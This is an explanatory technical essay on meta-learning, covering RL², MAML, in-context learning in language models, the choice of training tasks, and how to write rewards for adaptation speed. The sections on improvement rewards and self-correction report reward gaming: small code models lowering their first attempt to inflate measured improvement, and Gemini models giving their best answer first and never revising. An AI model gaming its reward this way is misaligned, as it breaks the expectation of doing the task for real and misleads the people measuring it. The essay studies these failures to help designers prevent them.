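The best strategy for this task depends on four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm, and not on the order in which they occurred. After $s$ wins and $f$ losses, an arm's expected payout is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. Suppose arm A has paid out in 6 of 10 pulls and arm B in 1 of 2. The estimates are 0.58 and 0.50, so A is the better choice if only one pull remains. With 88 pulls left, it makes sense to try B again, because two pulls reveal little about it and there is plenty of time to benefit if B turns out to be better.

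Wang and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 such tasks, froze its weights and tested it on 300 new ones. It lost less reward than two standard hand-designed strategies, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance.

What a network needs to remember depends on the task distribution. Suppose that in every task one arm pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%. A win on A is then exactly as informative as a loss on B, so a single tally is enough. Let $d$ be the number of wins on A and losses on B, minus the number of losses on A and wins on B. The odds that A is the better arm are $3^d$ to 1. Networks trained on linked arms like these did about as well as the Gittins index on linked arms. On independent arms, they did worse than a network trained on independent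 arms.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the outer loop can train a network to gather information deliberately. Each task had eleven arms. One paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid at most 1, but the amount it paid revealed which arm paid 5. The network had five pulls per task, and it learned to pull the informative arm once and then the best arm four times. This strategy earns about 20.6 on average, whereas trying the other arms one by one until finding the best earns about 11.

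The outer loop doesn't always find the best strategy. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 on average, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it matched the Gittins score. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

### Comparison with an ideal learner

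A Bayes-optimal agent knows the task distribution, updates its beliefs correctly after each observation and takes the action with the highest expected return. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argued that memory-based meta-learning pushes networks towards this ideal, for example when the training loss is cross-entropy. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all simple enough for the researchers to calculate the optimal strategy. In one prediction task, the network saw tosses of a biased coin and gave a probability for the next toss.

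The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents. To compare their internal states, Mikulik and colleagues gave both agents the same history, trained a small network to translate one agent's state into the other's, and checked whether the translated state produced the same output. Translating the trained network's state into the optimal agent's worked well, but the reverse was less accurate. In a coin-flip task, the optimal agent stores only the counts of heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained network reaches different states after these two sequences, because nothing in training rewards it for discarding the order.

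The match in outputs is stronger evidence than finding the counts in a network's memory, which would prove little by itself. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a large random network retains a trace of nearly all its input.

A Bayes-optimal predictor is calibrated on average over its task distribution, so a network that closely matches one is nearly calibrated there too. This calibration doesn't carry over to other distributions. Suppose a network is trained on coins with every degree of bias, all equally common. After three heads in a row, it should give heads a probability of 80%. If every coin in a later test is fair, the correct probability is 50%. Mikulik and colleagues also caution that in more complex tasks, training may not reach the optimal strategy, or the network may be unable to represent it.

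### In-context learning in language models

The ordinary text used to pretrain a language model contains many tasks that nobody designed for training. For example, a web page might list English words with their French translations. A model that works out the pattern from the first nine lines will predict the tenth better, so training on next-token prediction rewards it for learning from earlier text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3's pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop, with the task distribution "implicit in the pre-training data". On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples in its input, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

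The examples may have improved the scores by helping the model recognise a task it already knew from pretraining, rather than by teaching it a new one. Brown and colleagues used "meta-learning" to cover both possibilities. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), a study of how transformers learn in context, cites a finding by Min and colleagues that examples improved accuracy even when their labels were random. Examples with random labels can't teach the correct answers, but they can still show the model what kind of input and output to expect. In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu, Dutta and colleagues studied a family of models at successive stages of training and concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but is not an independent symbolic algorithm.

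Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning is a form of gradient descent. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argued that the examples produce something like gradients inside the model, so that in-context learning amounts to implicit fine-tuning. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) accepts that a transformer with suitable weights could work this way, but considers the claim too strong for real language models. One argument is that in-context learning is sensitive to the order of the examples, whereas a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order.

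The comparison with RL² is weakest when it comes to the task distribution. Mikulik and colleagues could calculate the ideal learner because they chose the distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution for a language model, so it is hard to know how close the model comes to ideal learning or whether a given task is unfamiliar to it.

### Choosing between weights and context

Learning from context is nearly optimal when the task is of a familiar kind and there are only a few examples. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained small transformers on synthetic curve-fitting tasks. With few examples, the transformers were about as efficient as the Bayes-optimal learner, but they often needed 1.5 times as many examples as that learner to reach high accuracy. They also give a theoretical argument that this inefficiency is inherent to in-context learning. The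 transformers were trained on sequences of 50 examples and tested with up to 100, so part of the measured inefficiency could come from the unfamiliar length.

Larger models show a similar advantage for weight updates. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial languages to 18 open models by fine-tuning and in context, using the same strings for both. They tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the same language. On different languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the one the model had learned. In-context results varied much more from model to model. The fine-tuning started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the results don't show how well it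 would work from a meta-learned start.

Fine-tuning takes more computation than in-context learning when the model learns the task, but less each time the model uses what it learned. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the context. During meta-training, a memory-based method avoids computing MAML's second derivatives, but it has to train on sequences long enough to contain a whole task.

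The best argument for updating weights is that it can help on unfamiliar tasks. A network with fixed weights can only apply the learning strategy it acquired in training, and more data won't help if that strategy is wrong for the task, but gradient descent can keep changing the model. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) compared MAML with RL² and VariBAD, a method that trains a separate network to infer the task from experience. The test tasks had goals, speeds or robot bodies outside the training range. In the table, 1 means the agent did as well as one trained from scratch on the new task, and 0 means it did no better than an untrained agent.

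| Method | Navigation | Navigation with rare rewards | Cheetah at new speeds | Cheetah to ant, or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| RL², weights fixed | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RL², weights updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, weights fixed | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, weights updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The memory-based methods mostly failed with fixed weights. When Xiong and colleagues let gradient descent continue on the new task, both methods recovered much of the lost performance, and VariBAD sometimes beat MAML. These updates used far more experience than the few attempts the fixed-weight methods need, so the scores measure eventual performance rather than adaptation speed. MAML got its score of zero for a different reason. It explored only where the training goals had been and never found a reward to learn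 from.

### Combining the two

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that uses context for recent details and weight updates for everything older. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step to reduce its prediction error on them, updating some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. As in MAML, the outer loop trains the starting weights by backpropagating through these steps. Each text is its own task, so training doesn't need a collection of separate datasets.

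Updating the weights helps much more when their starting values are meta-learned. In a small test on a model with no attention, updates from ordinary starting weights barely helped, but with meta-learned starting weights the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

At 3 billion parameters, the method had a slightly lower prediction loss than full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest contexts 2.7 times as fast. Most of its advantage came from the early part of each text, and some of it existed before the first update, so the lower loss is not purely a result of learning during the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the early advantage arises because the starting weights only have to suit the next stretch of text, since later updates will prepare the model for the rest.

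The updates compress what the model reads and lose details. The model with full attention retrieved a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 99% of the time, while the self-updating model retrieved it 6% of the time. Training also took 3.4 times as long at a context length of 8,000 tokens, the length usually used for most pretraining.

Memory is another obstacle. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes meta-training a model so that a gradient step on a text has the same effect as putting the text in the prompt. A batch of just 16 examples nearly filled the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor, and the model began to overfit after one pass through the data.

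Work from 2026 tries to make the combination practical for existing models. Many earlier designs needed special layers and pretraining from scratch, which *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) identifies as a major barrier for models with billions of parameters. Its method updates weights that a standard transformer already has, and does so after each large chunk of tokens rather than after every token. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) lets all of a model's layers share one set of rapidly changing weights. Its outer loop learns the starting values of those weights and the size of each update.

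## Choosing the training tasks

Whether a model learns through its weights or its context, the task distribution acts as its prior.

Suppose that half the coins in training land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The learner only has to work out which kind of coin it has. After four heads and a tail, its best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 79%, while a learner trained on coins with every degree of bias would estimate 71%. If the coin does land heads 80% of the time, the first learner has almost finished learning.

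If both learners are then given a fair coin, it is out of distribution for the first, because none of its training coins had that bias. After 53 heads and 47 tails, the second learner estimates a 53% chance of heads and the first estimates 80%. Under the first learner's prior, six more heads than tails gives odds of 4,096 to 1 that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. The prior that let the first learner adapt quickly also made it confident in this wrong estimate. Rewarding speed or calibration during training would not have prevented this, because both rewards are averages over the training coins.

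### When a model ignores the support set

A badly chosen set of tasks can also keep a model from learning how to learn. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin et al., 2019) showed that this happens when a single function can solve every training task. The model can then learn that function and ignore the support set.

In the main example from Yin and colleagues, a network has to predict from a picture how far an object on a table has turned from a reference position. Each object has its own reference position, so the network can't work out the angle from a picture of an unfamiliar object alone. The support set provides 15 pictures of the object with the correct angles. But they used only 50 objects for training, so a network could memorise the reference positions, recognise the object in each query picture and work out the angle without the support set.

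The test used 15 new objects, with angles rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Always answering 5 would give a mean squared error of about 8.3 if the angles were evenly spread. MAML's error was 5.39. A conditional neural process, which condenses the support set into a summary and keeps its weights fixed, had an error of 8.48, no better than always answering 5. The networks that memorised had lower training error than those that learned to use the support set, so choosing the run with the lowest training error would select a network that had memorised.

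Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

$$I(\hat{y};\, S \mid x, \theta) = 0$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $S$ the support set, $x$ the query input and $\theta$ the trained weights. The equation means that, given the query input and weights, the prediction doesn't depend on the support set.

Their remedy limits how much the weights can store. It adds random noise to the weights that stay fixed during a task and adds a penalty to the loss:

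$$\text{query loss} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big)$$

The penalty measures how far the distribution of noisy weights $q$ has moved from a standard bell curve $r$. Storing 50 reference positions requires precise weights and so incurs a large penalty, whereas reading the position from the support set does not. The penalty cut MAML's error to 2.26 and the neural process's to 2.89. Ordinary weight decay, which discourages large weights throughout the network, only cut the neural process's error to 6.86. If $\beta$ is too small, the network can still memorize, and if it is too large, the network can't do the task.

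Changing the tasks is often simpler. Renumbering the classes in every task, as in the moth example, prevents memorization. When Yin and colleagues gave each MiniImagenet class a permanent number, MAML's accuracy with one example per class was only 26.3%. The penalty raised it to 43.6%, slightly above the 41.1% of a simple nearest-neighbour method. MAML had reached 48.7% with renumbering in 2017.

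Renumbering doesn't suit every problem. If each task is a patient and the model has to recommend drugs, randomly assigning drugs to symptoms would destroy the medical knowledge the model needs. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) proposes turning one task into several. In the rotation example, this could mean adding the same random angle to every label in a task. Each new angle would give the object a new reference position.

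The inputs should not reveal the task either. Yin and colleagues found that MAML learned sine waves well until they added an input identifying each wave's amplitude, which led it to memorise the training tasks. A written instruction can have a similar effect on a language model. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trains models to infer rules from example images and answers, and finds that stating the rule in the training data greatly reduces the benefit of the training.

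### Testing whether the examples matter

A simple check for memorization is to remove the support set, shuffle its labels or replace it with another task's, and see whether the score falls. The check should cover training tasks as well as new ones, because a memorizing model keeps its high score on training tasks, but its score on new tasks may already be too low to fall much further.

Recent models have passed this check. In *Watch and Learn*, shuffling the answers or images among the examples lowered the trained models' accuracy by 33 to 52 percentage points, and removing the examples lowered it by 42 to 63. An untrained model's accuracy fell much less. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) tests a robot-control model that works from 20 demonstrations of a task. Swapping in another task's demonstrations reduced its success rate from 87.9% to 1.7% on familiar tasks and from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight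 held-out tasks.

A model that passes may still use the examples only to recognise a known task, as GPT-3 may have done. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) adds a condition that replaces the class names with arbitrary symbols. To beat chance in that condition, a model must learn the new names from the examples. The table shows the expected results for three kinds of model on a familiar classification task.

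| Change to the support set | Ignores the examples | Uses them to recognise a known task | Learns the labels from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Little change | Score falls | Score falls |
| Shuffle the labels | Little change | Little change | Score falls |
| Use arbitrary symbols as labels | Near chance | Near chance | Still beats chance |

### How many training tasks are enough

Researchers have studied this question mostly with small transformers that learn simple formulas in context. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced this setup, which is small enough that researchers can count the training tasks and calculate what an ideal learner would do.

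Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained a transformer on tasks that are each defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. An example consists of eight random inputs $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus some noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts each output from the examples before it. Training reuses a fixed collection of $M$ hidden lists, with fresh examples each time, and testing uses new lists.

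Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with two ideal learners. One knows the $M$ training lists and assumes that the task must be one of them. It estimates $w$ as a weighted average of those lists:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ was 0.25, so a list whose squared errors add up to 1 more than another's gets about a seventh of its weight. The other ideal learner is ridge regression, which allows for any list of numbers:

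$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising learner and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorising learner. Above that threshold, further training made it more like ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

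The memorising learner has the lowest possible training loss however many tasks there are, so the transformer generalised only because training did not reach that optimum. An outer loop that optimised the same reward more thoroughly could therefore produce a worse learner.

The threshold varies between setups. A smaller transformer needed only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, and the threshold roughly doubled each time the hidden list doubled in length, from 8 to 16 to 32. This is slow compared with the number of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the length of the list.

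*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) supports this picture and suggests a risk of long training. Gibson and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols, where each task had its own table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. With few tables, the transformer memorized them, and with very many it learned a general method and kept it. With an intermediate number, it learned the general method first and later switched to memorization. It used the general method for longer as the number of tables approached the upper threshold, which the researchers attribute to the limit on how many tables the network can store.

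*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar split in a theoretical model of regression with ten-dimensional inputs. The test loss rose during training with 10 training tasks and fell with 100. A larger model or a longer training run may therefore need more tasks. A developer should also track the score on held-out tasks throughout training, because training loss will keep improving while the model loses its ability to learn new tasks.

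### How varied the tasks must be

A model trained on many similar tasks may still be unable to learn a different one. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function families, such as straight lines and sine waves. Given examples from either family, the transformer identified the family and predicted almost as well as a model trained on that family alone.

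The model failed on sums of a line and a sine wave in similar proportions. Its predictions became erratic, even though it could learn each part separately. It also failed on sine waves with frequencies far above the usual training range. Only about 100 of a billion training sequences had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a GPT-2 model, which tended to fit unfamiliar functions with the kinds of function it had seen in training.

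Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how broad the training tasks must be. Each task was a list of ten numbers, scaled to be a point on a sphere. They trained only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole and tested on tasks from the whole sphere. An angle of 15° covers a small cap, and 180° covers the whole sphere. Each test used 50 examples.

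Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere. Adding noise to the examples moved this threshold to about 135°, but changing the transformer's depth did not affect it.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a 120° cap covers about 94% of a ten-dimensional sphere's surface, so the training tasks left out only about 6% of it. In three dimensions, where the transition was also near 120°, the cap covers 75%.

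Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks, training 480 models in all. A model needed both many tasks and a wide cap to succeed everywhere. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could learn new tasks only inside that cap.

Training on a broader range of tasks can also slow learning on familiar ones. With few examples, models trained on caps of up to 90° beat ordinary least squares, the standard general-purpose method, on tasks from their own cap. The models that worked everywhere performed much like least squares. If a reward for adaptation speed uses only narrow training tasks, it will favour models that specialise in those tasks.

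Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a different explanation for apparent success outside the training distribution. They trained on two separate groups of directions and tested on mixtures of the two that never occurred in training. For a simplified transformer, they proved that such mixtures add no error, given enough examples. If a test task instead lies at an angle $\theta$ to the span of the training directions, the error grows in proportion to $\sin^2\theta$, however many examples the model gets. Tests with a GPT-2 model gave consistent results.

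On this account, a model can learn any combination of its training tasks and nothing else. The evidence fits "nothing else" better than "any combination". The directions in even Goddard's narrowest cap can be combined to make every point on the sphere, yet the models trained on that cap failed outside it. Yadlowsky and colleagues likewise found that a transformer trained on formulas using 2 of 20 inputs did poorly on formulas using all 20, although every 20-input formula is a sum of 2-input ones. The training tasks probably need to cover the components of a new task, but a full transformer can also learn methods that work only on the combinations it was trained on.

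Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found in theory and in numerical experiments that making unusual tasks more common helps a model identify the right task when conditions change, but hurts generalisation when there are few training tasks. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that agents trained on more varied tasks lost less performance when they moved to new ones, but those with the most varied training learned the least over a long sequence of later tasks.

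### Where to get the tasks

Real tasks are the obvious choice when the developer knows how people will use the model. They have realistic noise and occur at roughly the same frequencies as in actual use, so confidence learned from them is more likely to be reliable there. But Raventós and colleagues note that instruction datasets for language models are expensive to collect and cover only a few domains. Ten thousand tasks from one website may also be so similar that they amount to little more than one family of tasks.

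A program can generate unlimited synthetic tasks, and some models for tabular data train entirely on synthetic datasets. The developer knows the correct answers, controls how often each kind of task appears and can sometimes calculate the ideal learner's score. But the program's assumptions become the learner's prior. A model trained only on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time will misjudge fair coins, however many coins it sees. Altering real tasks, for example by renaming labels or shifting angles, prevents memorization and keeps some of their realism.

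An adaptive curriculum chooses tasks according to how well the model is doing, and researchers have used this approach in large simulated worlds. The curriculum favours tasks the model solves some of the time, because a task where every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds gives the outer loop little information about which behaviour was better. This saves computation but changes the task distribution. If the curriculum keeps the success rate near 50% and users later bring tasks the model solves 90% of the time, the model will be underconfident unless it can tell easy tasks from hard ones. A developer who wants calibrated confidence could finish training on tasks in realistic proportions, then measure calibration on the same proportions.

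### Holding out whole families

Developers usually test a meta-learned model on tasks set aside at random, but this only tests whether it can handle new tasks of a familiar kind. The transformer that Yadlowsky and colleagues trained would have passed such a test on new lines and new sine waves. To find out whether a way of learning also works on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, a developer has to hold out whole families of tasks.

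Before training, the developer should group tasks by what they have in common, such as the program that generated them, the website they came from or the skill they require. The museum could hold out whole genera of moths, or all its beetles, instead of random species. Altered copies of a task must stay in the same group as the original. The developer also needs a separate set of families for choosing settings such as $\beta$ or the length of training, because repeated use of the test families would gradually fit the model to them.

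Reporting three scores helps: one for new tasks from training families, one for new combinations of familiar parts, and one for families with parts that were absent from training. The second score is the hardest to interpret. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that unseen combinations can differ from the training data to an unknown degree, and warns that many positive results for one class of models may be artifacts of benchmark design.

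The model should also be scored with support sets of several sizes, including an empty one. If it does well on a held-out task family with no examples, the family either was not new to it or did not require learning. This check matters most for language models, whose pretraining text may contain the held-out tasks.

Averages over held-out tasks can mislead as well. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, the robot-control model never succeeded on five of the eight held-out tasks, so its average success rate of 26.2% came from the other three. Thousands of test tasks from three families are still three samples of what a new family might be like, so a developer should report each family's score separately.

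## Writing a reward for adaptation speed

After setting up the tasks, the designer has to choose the reward that the outer loop maximises. Suppose a learner makes $K$ attempts at each task and scores $J(k)$ on attempt $k$. An attempt could be a game, an answer to a math problem, or a test after one more gradient step. The designer can turn these scores into a reward for learning quickly in at least six ways.

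- *Final score*, $J(K)$. MAML uses this kind of reward, since it counts only the loss after the inner loop.
- *Sum over attempts*, $\sum_k J(k)$, which RL² uses. Dividing it by $K$ gives the average height of the learning curve.
- *Discounted sum*, $\sum_k \gamma^{k-1} J(k)$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives early attempts more weight.
- *Attempts to threshold*, the first $k$ at which $J(k)$ reaches a chosen level. Fewer is better.
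- *Regret*, $\sum_k (J^* - J(k))$, where $J^*$ is the score of the best learner or policy available for comparison. Lower is better.
- *Improvement*, $J(K) - J(1)$.

In the table, three invented learners each make five attempts. C is identical to B except that it throws away its first attempt.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 |
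| Final score | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 2.85 | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 2.31 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Attempts to reach 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Attempts to reach 0.8 | never | 4 | 4 |
| Regret against a steady 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Improvement | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A has the highest sum, B and C tie on the final score, and C improves the most, even though it never outscores B on any attempt. With a threshold reward, the winner depends on where the designer sets the threshold, and scoring above it adds no reward. Two designers who both say they reward fast learning could therefore train very different models.

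Regret gives the same ranking as the sum as long as the comparison score is fixed for each task. It is easier to interpret when tasks differ in difficulty, because 0.6 may be a poor score on one task and nearly the best possible on another. But the comparison score has to be set independently of the learner's own attempts. If each learner were compared with its own best attempt, A would have a regret of 0.15 and B 1.8, and a learner that scored zero every time would have a regret of 0.

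*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) treats the sum and the final score as two settings of one objective. The designer excludes the first few attempts and adds up the scores of the rest. Excluding none gives the sum, and excluding all but the last gives the final score. Excluding just the first attempt puts B and C ahead of A, by 2.60 to 2.35. A learner can take more risks on attempts that don't count, which helps if early failures do no harm in practice.

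### Why improvement is unsafe to reward

Scoring improvement tries to separate what a learner picked up during the task from what it already knew. A's head start may have come entirely from earlier training. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) treats a large gap between performance before and after learning as a sign of a good meta-learner. The gap is an informative measurement, but using it as a reward encourages a learner to lose a point on the first attempt as much as to gain one on the last.

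In the earlier example with one weight and two quadratic tasks, one inner step from MAML's start lowers the summed loss by 0.80, to 0.070. From a start at −1, far from both solutions, the loss falls by 5.84 but ends at 0.656, more than nine times as high. From a start at −10, it falls by 192 and ends at 39.

A model rewarded for gains in accuracy can still raise its reward by doing worse on its first attempt, though it has less to gain this way because accuracy can't fall below zero. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in models of about a billion parameters trained to write a Python program and then revise it. Each version's score was the share of tests it passed. When the reward was the second score minus the first, training often widened the difference by lowering the first score.

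Subtracting a baseline that the learner can't change, such as the first score of a frozen copy of the model, stops the gaming but still rewards prior knowledge as much as learning. The baseline is constant for each task, so the reward ranks learners exactly as the final score does. A designer who wants to reward only learning has to use tasks that can't be solved from prior knowledge alone, for instance by renumbering the classes each time.

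A fixed baseline can still make training easier. In *Reinforcement Teaching* (Muslimani, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2023), a teacher network chooses training conditions for a student network. For example, it might choose where in a maze the student starts each practice run. The student begins with random weights, so the teacher cannot lower the student's first score.

The teacher's basic reward is −1 at every step until the student reaches a threshold. Early in training, this reward provides little information for comparing teachers, because every teacher whose student falls short gets the same total. Muslimani and colleagues therefore added the change in the student's score since the previous step. These changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the teacher can increase their sum only by raising the last score.

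They compared the area under the student's learning curve with and without this addition. With one version of the teacher, the area rose from 17.6 to 25.3 in a navigation task with four rooms, and from 16.4 to 29.7 in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. In a simple maze it rose from 57.4 to 62.1, but that increase could be due to chance.

### How summed reward can discourage exploration

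Under summed reward, C loses points for its wasted first attempt, but exploring often loses points too. Later attempts can in principle make up for the points lost to exploring, but *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) found that training may never produce an agent that does this.

One of their tests takes place on a dark grid, where the agent sees only its own position. Some squares hold a hidden reward, drawn uniformly from between −4 and 2, which the agent can collect once per episode. These rewards average −1, but a third of them are positive, and those average 1. An agent that returns only to the good squares therefore gains an average of a third of a point per later episode for each reward square it has tried. Over ten episodes, an agent that tries one of these squares in the first episode loses 1 point on average, then gains 3 over the other nine.

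This calculation assumes that the agent reliably returns to good squares. If it does so less than a third of the time, exploring loses points on average. Early in training the network moves almost at random, so exploring lowers its total and the outer loop trains it to stay still. It then finds no good squares, so it can't learn to return to them.

Over ten episodes, RL² and VariBAD earned an average reward of 0.2 and rarely moved. HyperX, which adds a bonus for visiting new states and phases it out during training, earned −0.2. First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, earned 2.0. When they changed the rewards to range from 0 to 2, so that trying a square never reduced the total, the other three methods explored and earned reasonable totals.

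The same pattern appeared in a bandit task. One safe arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The others averaged 0, but at least one of them was usually better than the safe arm. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total reward of 50 over 100 pulls. Its average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling and 127.7 for First-Explore. When the safe arm gave 0 instead, RL² learned to explore and did well, even though less reward was available. Wang and colleagues had earlier used summed reward to train a network to seek information, but in their eleven-arm task, pulling the informative arm meant giving up very little reward.

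The reward in these experiments is sound, because the strategy with the highest sum does explore, but training fails to find that strategy. In a shorter trial, exploring would lower the sum. With only three episodes on the dark grid, an agent can't regain the reward it loses by trying a square, so it does best by standing still. A designer who wants exploration there has to leave the rewards from some attempts out of the sum.

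Stadie and colleagues did this in E-RL², a small change to RL². They divide each task's episodes into exploring and exploiting ones. The network still receives the rewards from exploring episodes as input, but the outer loop counts them as zero. Low rewards while exploring therefore don't reduce the outer loop's score, and exploring is worthwhile if it leads to higher scores later.

Krazy World is a grid game in which the meaning of the colours and the effects of the controls change from task to task. Ordinary RL² tended to find one goal square and stop exploring, while E-RL² reached the highest final score of the four methods tested. In a set of mazes, E-RL² solved many, while RL² succeeded only sporadically.

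A related problem with MAML is that its outer gradient doesn't credit the first attempts for producing useful data. Stadie and colleagues added a term that does, and called the result E-MAML. It learned Krazy World faster than MAML but ended at about the same level, and they left open whether better exploration explained the gain. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a later analysis found that E-MAML explores better than MAML but has trouble assigning credit to individual actions.

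First-Explore trains two policies within one network. The exploring policy plays an episode, then the exploiting policy receives the record of all the exploration so far and plays its own episode. Training reinforces exploiting episodes that match or beat the best earlier score, and exploring episodes that lead directly to a new best score.

After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploration episodes and keep the number that gives the highest summed reward. The sum still determines how much the agent explores, but it does not affect the weights. On the dark grid, exploring for two episodes and exploiting for the remaining eight worked best.

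The exploring policy's reward is a form of improvement, but it is harder to game. Each exploring episode gets credit only for the exploiting episode right after it, so the policy gains nothing by holding back information to make a later improvement look bigger. However, an episode also gets no credit for enabling better exploration later.

The method also worked in a more complex maze, where the agent navigated with simulated distance sensors and each reward location had only a 30% chance of being good. First-Explore earned 0.47 on average, while the best possible strategy would earn at most 0.64. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin in place and earned exactly 0.

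### Degenerate first attempts in self-correction

Language models that correct their own answers can fail in both of these ways. They can make the first answer worse so that there is more to improve, or perfect the first answer and never learn to revise. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports the second problem in Google's Gemini models.

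In this setup, the model answers a question, is told there might be an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash was less accurate on the second answer. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, it got 52.6% right on the first answer and 41.4% on the second.

Kumar and colleagues first tried rewarding only the second answer. Accuracy rose on both answers, but the gap between them did not grow, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. On the training problems, this strategy earns as much reward as real correction. Kumar and colleagues compare it to the memorization that Yin and colleagues described.

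SCoRe has two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for its second answer, and a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. Because the model can't make its first answer much better or worse, it can increase its reward mainly by revising well.

In the second stage, both answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second answer also earns a bonus:

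$$10\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two answers. The rewards and the bonus sum to $11r_2 - 9r_1$. Training both answers on that total would favor a wrong first answer, since a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11 and two right answers only 2. SCoRe avoids this by giving each answer credit only for its own reward. The bonus goes to the second answer, when the first is already fixed.

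With this design, the bonus also has the same effect, on average, as making the second answer count eleven times as much. If the first answer was wrong, the second scores 11 for being right and 0 for being wrong. If the first was right, the second scores 1 for being right and −10 for being wrong. In both cases, a right second answer scores 11 points more than a wrong one.

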